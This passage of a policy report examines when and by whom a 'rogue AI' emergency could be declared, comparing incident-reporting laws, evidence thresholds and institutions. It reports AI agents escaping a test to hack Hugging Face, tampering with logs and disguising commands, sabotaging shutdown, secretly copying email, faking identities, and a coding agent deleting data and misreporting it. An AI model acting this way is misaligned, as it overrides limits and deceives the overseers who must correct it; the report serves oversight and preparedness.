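The study also discusses SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1bn in damage without explaining that they are part of the law's definition of catastrophic risk. An incident is reportable if stolen model weights or loss of control of a model causes even one injury.

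Gomez and colleagues describe California's rule on deception as the only current trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm. New York's law contains the same rule but is not yet in force. The Code's five-day trigger is a second exception if a cybersecurity breach counts as a serious incident by itself. A company that reads the AI Act's definition strictly would conclude that it doesn't.

### How the rules would apply to real and imagined agents

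The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is a good test of these rules, because people at OpenAI noticed signs of trouble well before it happened.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the 27 June alert |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reach the internet without permission | About 30 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity by test agents, and on-call staff let the test continue | 0 |
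| July | The agents break into Hugging Face | Less than 19 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, which it has reported to law enforcement | 19 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents were its own | 24 after |

The next table applies each rule to this incident and to the imagined agents on three clouds. The classifications are unofficial.

| Rule | Hugging Face break-in | Agents on three clouds |
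|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not reportable, unless the agents deceived OpenAI | Not reportable without injury or deception |
| RAISE Act | Same result, if it had been in force | Same result |
| EU Code | Reportable within five days as a cyberattack | Reportable within five days of a developer learning that its model is involved |
| US cyber levels | Level 2, with a case for level 3 | Level 2, with a case for level 3 |
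| The eight criteria | Escalate, once OpenAI knew the agents were its own | Alert, until someone establishes that nobody controls the agents |

SB 53 probably did not require a report about the Hugging Face break-in, because it injured no one. The best argument for a duty to report is that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. But agents can escape through a gap in a company's defences without deceiving anyone. OpenAI could also have argued that its test was designed to elicit hacking, although such a test is not necessarily designed to elicit deception of the developer.

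The EU Code applies much more clearly, because its wording includes cyberattacks and the agents carried one out. The AI Act's list of harms is less certain to apply, since it is debatable whether having to rebuild some machines and replace some credentials amounts to "serious harm to property".

On the facts known on 16 July, the Hugging Face break-in seems to fit level 2 on the US scale, which covers possible harm to national interests. An official could have defended level 3, for likely harm, by arguing that many companies depend on the models and data Hugging Face hosts, and that tampering with them could have done wide damage.

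The eight criteria lead to different conclusions on 16 July and 21 July, although the harm was the same on both days. On 16 July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents had broken in, and they might have been working for a criminal. By 21 July, it was clear that a developer had lost control of its own agents, which is a ground for immediate escalation.

A more basic problem in the case of the three clouds is that all these reporting duties fall on the developers of AI models, and on that Friday no developer knows that its model is involved. The cloud providers can see the agents but have no duty under these rules unless they also develop such models. Under the Code, signatories should look for signs of incidents in police reports, news and social media, and make it easy for outsiders to report incidents to them, but a cloud provider would still have to guess which developer to call.

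Suppose a developer did recognise its model that Friday, and every rule required it to report. If the agents doubled every three days, there would be twice as many by New York's deadline on Monday, about three times as many by the EU's five-day deadline on Wednesday, and 32 times as many by the end of California's 15 days. A 15-day deadline is far too long for an emergency that is still growing, though it may suit officials who want to learn from accidents.

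### Which delays a better trigger would have shortened

None of these deadlines would have made OpenAI disclose its responsibility sooner than 21 July, when it told the public. If it first learned that day that its agents were involved, the EU Code gave it until 26 July to report, while New York's rule would have given it until 24 July and California's until 5 August.

OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face's, mainly because OpenAI didn't yet know where its agents had been. A legal deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident doesn't make the company notice it any sooner. OpenAI might have avoided most of the delay if it had kept better logs and checked them as soon as Hugging Face described an autonomous intruder.

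In this incident, the choice of what triggers a report mattered much more than the deadline for sending it. People had already noticed something wrong in the weeks before the break-in. If a law had required a report whenever agents under test reached the internet without permission, OpenAI would have had to send one after the escape in late May. Even with California's 15-day deadline, officials would have received it by mid-June, before the alert of 27 June and well before the break-in.

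A report would not by itself have stopped the test, but having to explain the escape to a regulator might have led OpenAI's managers to take it more seriously. On-call staff would then have been more likely to halt the test at the next alert. An official who remembered the report might also have called OpenAI on 16 July, when Hugging Face described agents of unknown origin. But these benefits depend on somebody reading the reports and acting on them, which current law does little to ensure. A rule that also required the company to stop the test would have been more reliable.

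A rule that raised the alarm when an AI agent connected to an outside server without permission would be easy to apply. An engineer can usually check network logs for such a connection without having to decide whether the company has lost control or how likely a catastrophe is. The rule would miss some dangerous systems. An agent that was allowed to use the internet could go wrong without making a forbidden connection, and one that had tampered with the logs might not show up in them.

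The main objection is that the trigger might produce too many reports. Developers run many tests, and some unauthorised connections will be trivial, such as an agent downloading a missing piece of software. A short, confidential notice within 24 hours would keep the burden low, and a regulator could ask for a full report only if the agent had reached someone else's computer.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many notices this would produce. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The reports will leave out most escapes that hurt no one, because developers don't have to report them.

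## How much evidence should be enough to declare a rogue AI emergency?

Officials who are notified that an AI agent has connected to an outside server without permission have reason to ask questions, but most such connections will be harmless. To show that they face a rogue AI, they would need evidence that an AI is acting, that no person is directing it, that it persists or spreads, and that its developer cannot stop it.

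Officials can declare an emergency without knowing what the AI wants, because an agent that keeps copying files after everyone responsible has tried to stop it is dangerous whether or not it has intentions. This holds even if, as Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects, talk of agents "going rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military AI, proposes a test that does not depend on intentions, under which control has failed when accountable people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's unauthorised actions in the time they have.

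### What officials would have to show

The easiest thing to show is usually that an AI is acting, although speed alone is weak evidence of this. The intruder at Hugging Face took more than 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. That is more than two a minute, day and night. No person could manage that by hand, but an ordinary attack script could. Better evidence would be an agent's instructions left on a compromised machine, or signs that the intruder had read an unfamiliar error message and written new code to get around it. Investigators might find such evidence within hours or days. Hugging Face publicly blamed an autonomous agent system three days after the attack ended.

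Showing that no person directs the AI is much harder, because criminals use agents too. AND Magazine's *Part 2*, a commentary on AI incidents, describes an FBI alert of 13 November about hackers using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool that automates break-ins from reconnaissance to data theft. If a criminal starts such a tool and leaves it running unattended, it may leave the same traces as an agent with no owner.

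Apparent signs of a human owner can also mislead. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent in one of its tests had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. An investigator who found the fake identities first might have looked for the people behind them.

The best evidence that nobody directs the agents would come from a developer that recognised them as its own and could show it had not told them to attack. In July this took a week from the end of the attack. In Willison's timeline, OpenAI traced an attack on its internal systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI confirmed to Hugging Face that its models were responsible roughly ten days after the intrusion.

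OpenAI had logs to check, but if the agents ran on a stolen model, or on one that anyone can download, the developer might have no records of them and it might be impossible to prove that they had no owner. Officials could instead use a test that they can complete, such as whether anyone who controls the agents comes forward within 24 hours.

Details can keep changing long after a developer accepts responsibility. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face corrected its account of third parties' involvement on 30 July. The research groups METR and Redwood Research did not publish their independent analysis until 26 August, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. A government that insisted on independent confirmation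 would have had to wait until six weeks after the attack ended.

Officials need at least two observations at different times to show that an AI persists or spreads. If providers remove the agents and the agents return under new accounts, the AI is persisting. Growth takes a little longer to establish. A population that doubles every three days grows by about 26% a day, so providers that saw 100 agents on Friday would see about 126 on Saturday, 159 on Sunday and 200 on Monday. Saturday's increase might only mean that people were searching harder. That explanation would be less convincing by Monday, especially if the new agents were on machines that providers had already checked.

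Officials should also consider whether the AI is copying itself or only gaining access to more machines. According to Willison's timeline, the July intruder gained administrator rights over several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours, but human attackers can gain access quickly too. An AI copying its own weights to new machines would be more alarming, because the copies could keep running after the developer switched off the original.

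The quickest way to find out whether a developer can stop its agents is for the developer to revoke their credentials, switch off the machines they run on, and check whether the activity continues. When the AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during its tests on 28 July, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. If the agents are running from a copy of the model on somebody else's servers, the developer may have no way to shut them down, and cloud providers would have to try instead.

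Anyone who tries to stop a rogue AI needs independent records of whether it stopped. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military logistics system that confirms an order to stop while a second agent keeps changing shipments through another service. The agents in the July incident tried to tamper with logs and disguise the commands they were running. METR and Redwood found such disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, although the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people.

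A rule that required proof of all four claims would not have produced a declaration in July. By the time OpenAI knew that the agents were its own, Hugging Face had ended the attack, so nobody established that OpenAI could not stop the agents. That might be the right result for a break-in that did limited damage, but the rule would have been just as slow if the agents had been attacking hospitals.

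Officials can also suspect a rogue AI without evidence for any of the claims. In November 2026, outages affected Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact believed superintelligence could be responsible. Mullin himself was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to a router installation at the regulator, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft, and nobody had found an AI acting on any of the affected systems.

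### Which warning signs could people see in the wild?

In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026), IST proposed seven indicators that people may be losing control of an AI system. It borrowed the method from intelligence agencies, which distinguish an "indicator" (a behaviour to watch for) from an "indication" (evidence that the behaviour is happening). The last column of the table gives an unofficial judgement of what someone outside the developer could see.

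| Indicator | Behaviour | Possible evidence | Visible to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing a goal its developer did not intend while appearing to behave well | Missing or inconsistent records of its reasoning, invented explanations | Rarely |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems, to escape human control | Behaviour that changes with how susceptible the user is | Sometimes, by comparing many users' experiences |
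| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | Different answers in tests and in real use | Sometimes, but it can look like ordinary error |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Resistance to deactivation, hidden errors | Yes, if outsiders try to shut it down |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, tools or help beyond its permissions | Unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests, data transfers | Yes, to cloud providers and network operators |
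| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal because training did not reveal the difference | Good results in training, then failures in new situations | The failure is visible, but its cause may not be |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less safe or truthful | Unrecorded changes to the model, subtle changes in its answers | Only slowly, by repeating the same tests |

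Unauthorised resource acquisition is the most useful of the seven in an emergency. Cloud providers and network operators can see it without access to the model, and it is directly relevant to whether an AI is spreading. Self-preserving behaviour helps show that a developer cannot stop its system, but it may not become visible until somebody tries to stop the system.

The other five depend heavily on information that the developer holds. Hindustan Times describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, so outsiders had no stolen email to notice.

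Even a developer may see only an ambiguous symptom. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident lists two earlier events involving Artifactory, an internal software service. In May, agents used it to communicate with each other in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. Someone who saw only the outage could reasonably have looked first for a technical fault.

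The indicators also appear fairly often when there is no emergency. IST reports that all seven have already turned up across experiments, academic research and products in use. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Such results are good reasons to take the risk seriously, but an official who saw one of these behaviours in a new system would learn little about whether it was out of control.

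IST combines the indicators into warning levels from 0 to 5, but the levels are hard to use as a threshold for declaring an emergency. At level 5, which IST labels "emergency", control mechanisms have been compromised, corrective measures do not work and harm is occurring on a large scale. Declaring at that point would be too late, since IST warns that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by level 4.

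IST also does not make clear how many of the conditions for level 4 a case must meet. They include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database, filled it with more than 4,000 fake user records, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. IST counts three indicators in this case, which also involved concealment and harm. If any one condition is enough, this accident at a single company would be a level 4 event, but if all are necessary, officials would have to wait until such incidents were widespread.

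### How officials responded in simulated emergencies

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise required participants to respond before they knew what they faced. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each session lasted about two hours, and participants played senior members of the US National Security Council.

The scenario began with a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. One week later in the story, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

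Participants' preferred response depended on who they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese military action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

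They still found some no-regret measures: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might have been compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Officials can therefore take these steps before they have shown that no person is directing the attack. They need that evidence mainly for diplomatic and military decisions.

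In the European exercises of 2026, Shamir and colleagues asked senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France to respond to criminals who were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. Later in the scenario, anyone could download a rival model with similar abilities and few safeguards. People directed the attacks throughout, so the exercises did not test how officials would recognise a rogue AI.

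Officials in the scenario had no agreed threshold for when the attacks became a national crisis, so participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also depended on FlowGPT's developer for information about its risks. The government in the scenario had publicly backed and funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure. A minister in that position has a motive to keep asking for more evidence, and a threshold agreed beforehand would make that harder.

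Exercises like these are good at revealing missing plans and unnoticed disagreements. They cannot show how likely a rogue AI is, or what probability should be enough to act on. In the American scenario, the organisers told participants after a week that AI agents were responsible, so nobody had to decide whether a 30% chance was enough, or how to raise that estimate to 60%.

The exercises also do not show how a real cabinet would behave when its members' careers and its citizens' lives were at stake. Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33 of the 50 places in the American exercise, and current or former government officials filled the other 17. The European officials' experience suggests that an agreed threshold would save time, but RAND reports no comparison with groups that had one, so nobody knows how much time it would save.

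### One standard for every declaration

One possible answer is to require strong evidence before any declaration, perhaps near-certainty on all four claims. This would have prevented a declaration over the November outages. It would also protect the public from a government that wanted emergency powers for other reasons and blamed an AI to get them.

But strong evidence may arrive too late to be useful, as it did in July, and an AI that hides could delay it indefinitely. Supporters of a high standard can reply that people can start defending themselves without a declaration. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, without any emergency powers. This reply works only when everybody cooperates. A government most needs the power to give orders when a cloud provider refuses to disconnect a profitable customer, or when three providers each wait for the others to act first.

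The opposite answer is to declare on reasonable suspicion, because the worst outcome would be far more harmful than a false alarm. IST argues that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. That is an argument for preparing, but some people would apply the same reasoning to declaring an emergency. The WHO's May 2026 declaration, made with eight confirmed cases in Ituri, is an encouraging precedent.

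A low standard would produce many false alarms. If officials always declared an emergency at a probability of exactly 5%, there would be 19 false alarms for every real emergency. A rogue AI is also harder to recognize than Ebola, which epidemiologists knew from earlier outbreaks, because faulty software or criminals using AI tools can be mistaken for one. False alarms are most dangerous if a declaration makes every emergency power available at once, because officials could then shut down a national network over a few odd accounts.

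Defenders of the low standard can answer that a declaration could expire after a few days and allow only mild measures. Then 19 false alarms might be acceptable for the sake of catching one real emergency early. This answer is convincing, but it implies that stronger measures need stronger evidence.

### A standard that rises with the cost of each measure

Officials can set a separate threshold for each measure, using the rule from the three-cloud example. A measure that costs C is worth taking now if the probability of a rogue AI is above C ÷ (C + D), where D is the loss that delay would add. The table sets D at $31bn, the loss added by a 15-day wait in that example, and assumes that each measure alone would avert all of that loss.

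The last column shows how much evidence officials would need if they started with a one in 1,000 estimate of the chance of a rogue AI. Each piece of evidence is independent of the others and four times as likely with a rogue AI as without one. The costs and examples are illustrative.

| Cost of measure | Example | Act now if the probability is above | Pieces of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
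| $1m | Preserving logs and telephoning account owners | 0.003% | 0 |
| $200m | Disconnecting the suspicious accounts for two days | 0.6% | 2 |
| $2bn | Disconnecting them for 20 days | 6% | 4 |
| $50bn | Shutting down networks across several regions | 62% | 6 |

Officials could justify the telephone calls on their initial suspicion alone, but would need to think a rogue AI more likely than not before shutting down regional networks. Using a single standard for both decisions would get at least one of them wrong. With a probability threshold of 62%, officials would wait for six pieces of evidence before making the calls, while with a threshold of 0.003% they would shut down the networks without any evidence.

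It is optimistic to assume that each measure would avert the whole loss, especially the cheapest one. Telephoning account owners does not contain a rogue AI by itself. If the calls led to action that prevented only 1% of the added loss, or $310m, the threshold for making them would rise about a hundredfold, to 0.3%. Officials would then need only one piece of evidence before calling.

The $50bn network shutdown costs more than the $31bn that delay would add, so it makes sense only if officials would have to shut down the networks anyway once they knew the AI was rogue. Acting early would then save the $31bn without adding to the final bill. If a cheaper measure could end the emergency, officials should not shut down the networks even if they were certain the AI was rogue.

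If a milder measure has partly worked, officials also need stronger evidence to justify a harsher one. Suppose disconnecting the accounts had already prevented nine-tenths of the added loss. Shutting down the networks could then save only another $3.1bn, and officials would need to be 94% sure to justify it. They should therefore normally try the milder measure first, if there is time to see whether it works.

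There may not be time to escalate gradually. An intelligent adversary could treat each mild measure as a warning and prepare for the next. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period after a capable AI escapes and before it sets up backup copies of itself. Officials who escalated one step at a time could waste that window.

The rule can allow for this, because the loss from delay is much larger while the window is open. If waiting would add $310bn instead of $31bn, the threshold for the $50bn measure would fall from 62% to 14%. Officials don't have to start with the mildest measure when they have good reason to think only a stronger one would take effect in time.

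A more serious objection is that nobody can estimate these probabilities. Mullin said in a television interview that he was 98% certain the November outages were not cyberattacks. Taken literally, that leaves a 2% chance that they were, which is above the table's 0.6% threshold for a $200m measure, even though investigators had found no sign of an attack. An estimate given in an interview is not enough to justify spending that much.

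Precise probability estimates matter less for the measures at either end of the table. An official who cannot tell a 0.1% chance from a 2% chance should preserve the logs and leave the networks running either way. Precision matters more for measures that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A government could set observable conditions for these measures in advance, such as the same agents appearing at two providers and no owner answering within 24 hours. Experts would still have to judge how strongly such conditions point to a rogue AI, but they could do so before an emergency.

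### Automatic measures and authorised ones

Gruetzemacher's three classes of response also become harsher as the threat grows, from steps that affect at most a single data centre (Class 0) to widespread shutdowns of critical infrastructure such as electricity (Class 2). For Class 2 he requires "extremely high-confidence verification" and approval at the highest political level, because such shutdowns would probably harm billions of people. The cost rule also requires high confidence for such a step. If a shutdown cost $1tn and delay would add $31bn, officials would have to be 97% sure, and even then it would make sense only if nothing milder could end the emergency. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that such confidence may not come quickly, which is one reason he treats Class 2 as a last resort. His framework does not cover how to detect and verify a loss of control, so it does not explain how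 officials would become that sure.

Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, and engineers have to decide in advance how much evidence should trigger them. A low threshold is reasonable if the interruption does little harm and people can quickly reverse it, as when a provider automatically pauses any account that opens hundreds of others within an hour. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, where a false alarm would be catastrophic. He makes a possible exception for cases in which people have lost the ability to carry out a shutdown themselves.

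One proposal would require higher approval for each harsher step officials take against an adversarial AI. But in the first hours, nobody may know whether they are dealing with an accident or an adversary. A circuit-breaker that causes little disruption is useful in both cases, but resetting it quickly is safe only after an accident, because an adversarial AI could stay quiet until the accounts reopened. The circuit-breaker could therefore pause accounts automatically, with a person deciding when to reopen them.

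Ending an emergency needs its own standard of evidence. Gruetzemacher would keep each measure against an adversarial AI in place until officials had verified that the threat was gone. He suggests that such an AI might hide pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, along with a program that would restart it when the news showed restrictions easing. Nobody could search every device, so officials might never be able to prove the threat was gone, and a costly measure could last indefinitely. They could instead lift the most expensive measures first and keep the cheap monitoring that would detect the AI if it returned.

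Under a graded standard, the unexplained agents at three cloud providers would be enough on Friday to justify preserving logs, telephoning the account owners and pausing the accounts that could not safely keep running. By Saturday evening, if no owner had come forward and the agents had returned after the providers removed them, officials would have fair evidence for three of the four claims: that an AI was acting, that no person directed it, and that it persisted. That should be enough to declare an emergency if the declaration expired within days and allowed only reversible measures, such as ordering all three providers to disconnect the accounts.

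Officials would not yet need to show that the developer could not stop the agents, because they might not know who the developer was. Before going further, they should need evidence that the developer could not stop the agents and that disconnecting the accounts had failed. A regional network shutdown would require a separate decision, and officials would have to believe that a rogue AI was more likely than not. Some criminals with good tools would also meet the conditions for Saturday's declaration. The government would then have raised a false alarm about a rogue AI, but it would also have disconnected a criminal's agents from three clouds.

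## Which institution should declare a rogue AI emergency?

By Saturday evening, officials in the three-cloud case would have enough evidence for a short emergency declaration, but it is unclear who could sign it. Whoever signs needs information about the agents, the expertise to interpret it and the legal power to give companies orders. In most countries, different bodies hold these three things.

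| | Who would probably know first | Who could judge the evidence | Who has legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Cloud providers and AI developers | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CISA, FBI | The president, within limits set by Congress; state governors |
| United Kingdom | The same companies | AI Security Institute, NCSC | Senior ministers |
| European Union | The same companies | The AI Office and its scientific panel | The European Commission over AI models on the market; national governments over emergencies |
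| China | Chinese cloud providers and developers | Cyberspace Administration, research institutes | The State Council and the national legislature |

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three hypothetical crises in the United States. In one, an AI system escapes control while automating its developer's research. Some of the company's employees see the danger coming but do not know whom in government to call.

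Wasil and colleagues recommended a hotline staffed by people who could recognise an AI emergency, and a government unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. They also wanted regular drills, agreed triggers for activating response plans, and a clearer division of responsibility among agencies.

A year later, the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that clear thresholds were still lacking for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments relied mainly on developers to test and monitor their own models, and outsiders did little to check the results. The report recommended that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and consider compulsory reporting. Its main recommendations divide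 the work among developers, AI safety institutes and government departments but do not choose one body to declare an emergency.

### The United States

The federal government might learn of a rogue AI late. No federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian newspaper article from November 2026, and bills to require such reports stalled in Congress. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but mostly about incidents that have already hurt someone, and it does not have to pass them on to the federal government.

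In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking other computers "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Delo points out that the accord does not require them to notify a regulator and sets no deadlines for reporting.

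The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, is probably the civilian body best placed to judge a model's behaviour. It tests models with their developers' agreement but has no power to stop a model. Delo puts the center's annual budget at $15m, compared with almost $90m for the UK's AI Security Institute, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers only one.

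CISA knows more about computer networks than about AI models. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency gave its staff internal guidance on what senior officials need to know about major threats and its ability to respond. Better briefings could shorten the decision lag. But CISA can order systems offline only at federal civilian agencies, as it did with SolarWinds' software, so it could not order a cloud provider to disconnect a private customer.

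The president can declare a national emergency within minutes, but the declaration only allows the use of powers that Congress has already granted. These powers are poorly suited to a rogue AI. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, but only if the threat comes wholly or largely from abroad. An American company's model running on American servers would probably not qualify.

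Section 706 of the Communications Act allows the president to close wire communication facilities, but only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. To use this power against a rogue AI, government lawyers would have to argue that software nobody controls can create a threat of war, and that a data centre is a communication facility. A court might still block the order. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, although he claimed that a strike would endanger troops in Korea.

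Most cloud providers would probably cooperate with an urgent request from the White House. Legal power matters when a company refuses, or when its lawyers advise waiting for a binding order because a disconnected customer might sue.

California's governor has broader powers in some respects, including the power to commandeer private property during a state of emergency. State law lists "cyberterrorism" among the conditions that can justify declaring one. The list is not exhaustive, so a rogue AI could qualify even if it did not count as cyberterrorism. The Office of Emergency Services could advise the governor to act. However, the governor's orders would apply only within California, and many of the largest data centres are in Virginia and Texas.

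### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which sounds like a candidate for declaring a rogue AI emergency. He chose the name because he had ordered federal agencies five days earlier to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In his post, reproduced in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), he tasked it with coordinating the federal government's efforts and its dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and the public.

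The post names four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Neither list includes anyone from the Department of Homeland Security, which contains CISA, or the Department of Commerce, which contains the testing centre.

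As of early December 2026, the Force appears to have no legal powers of its own. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes it as a coordinator rather than a conventional regulator, and Delo agrees. The Force's members can use the powers of their own offices, so Ferguson could investigate a company for deceiving consumers. But nothing suggests that the Force can declare an emergency, demand a developer's logs or order a shutdown.

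The Force could still lead to something stronger. It has 120 days, until around the end of January 2027, to report on the risks of AI and the role the government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). It will also review how the government learns of AI incidents and how the government could respond better under existing law. Because the Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, it could quickly warn the president, who can declare a national emergency.

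The Justice Department has set up a companion body, the Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that it will coordinate investigations and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that prosecutors should, on request, notify the task force before they bring charges in AI cases, but can skip this step when there is an imminent threat to public safety. That exception should prevent the task force from slowing an urgent case. But its purpose is to pursue foreign states, criminals and companies that misuse AI, and a rogue AI by definition has no such actor behind it.

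### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK already has more of the necessary expertise and legal powers. The AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models and has staff who could interpret an unfamiliar agent's behaviour. The National Cyber Security Centre can investigate the networks the agent is using. Neither can give orders to an AI developer or cloud provider, but under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 ministers can make temporary emergency regulations with the force of law.

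The Act defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes injury, damage to property, and disruption to communications or to supplies of energy, money and food. The government may act when such an event "is about to occur", so it does not have to wait for harm. It must be satisfied that new rules are urgently needed and that existing law may not be enough.

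These conditions would allow an early declaration over agents spreading through three clouds, if ministers could explain how the agents threatened serious damage. A declaration would be harder to justify for an AI that was quietly copying itself and paying its bills. Ministers might also hesitate because they have no experience of using the Act's emergency powers. Even for COVID-19, they relied on public health law and a new Act of Parliament instead.

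Gruetzemacher notes that Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote a 2026 paper on gaps in how the UK government handles the risk of losing control of AI. One gap is apparent from the division of roles. The institute that would recognise the danger relies on developers to share information voluntarily, and the ministers who could act on its advice have no published threshold for doing so.

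The European Union has almost the opposite arrangement, with strong powers over developers but weak ones over emergencies. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. That is a low standard of evidence, and the panel doesn't have to wait for a politician. The European Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model, ask its provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine companies that don't comply.

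Withdrawing a model from the market does not stop copies already running on other people's machines. The Commission would need help from national governments, which remain responsible for national security, to disconnect those copies. The AI Office could supply the evidence for an emergency declaration, but a national government, such as Germany's or Ireland's, would have to make it.

### China

China's government has gone furthest in writing AI into its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs widespread monitoring. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. The listing gives officials a reason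 to watch for AI emergencies but does not set a threshold for declaring one.

More detailed guidance came in September 2025 from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Its guidelines for generative AI services divide incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Chinese emergency plans normally call these levels particularly serious, serious, relatively serious and general, with more senior authorities taking charge as the level rises. The guidelines also follow the four phases in China's Emergency Response Law:

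1. Prevention and preparedness, before anything has happened.
2. Monitoring and early warning, for which the guidelines recommend automated, real-time checks on what goes into and comes out of a model.
3. Response and rescue.
4. Recovery and reconstruction, after which companies assess how well they responded.

TC260 took its ten categories from a national standard for cybersecurity incidents, which grades them by the importance of the affected system, the operator's losses and the harm to society. If officials graded a rogue AI the same way, an agent that had copied itself to an unimportant server would get a low rating, as it would under CISA's scoring system. Zhang and colleagues point out that Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that developers commit in advance to taking specific safety measures once a model reaches a dangerous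 level of capability.

China can report and act quickly once officials recognise an incident. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. California's deadline is 15 days. Under China's constitution, the State Council can declare a state of emergency in part of a province, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can declare one for a whole province or the country.

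An official in Beijing may have ample power to shut down a model but struggle to find out whether anyone has lost control of it. China has no central AI safety body. According to Delo, the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the planning commission and the science ministry share oversight. Some of these agencies lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or its internal logs.

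### The US–China incident channel

A rogue AI could cross borders within hours, and the US and China might each suspect the other of sending it. Participants in RAND's exercises wanted to cooperate with China or confront it depending on whom they blamed. On 25 and 26 September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced they would set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

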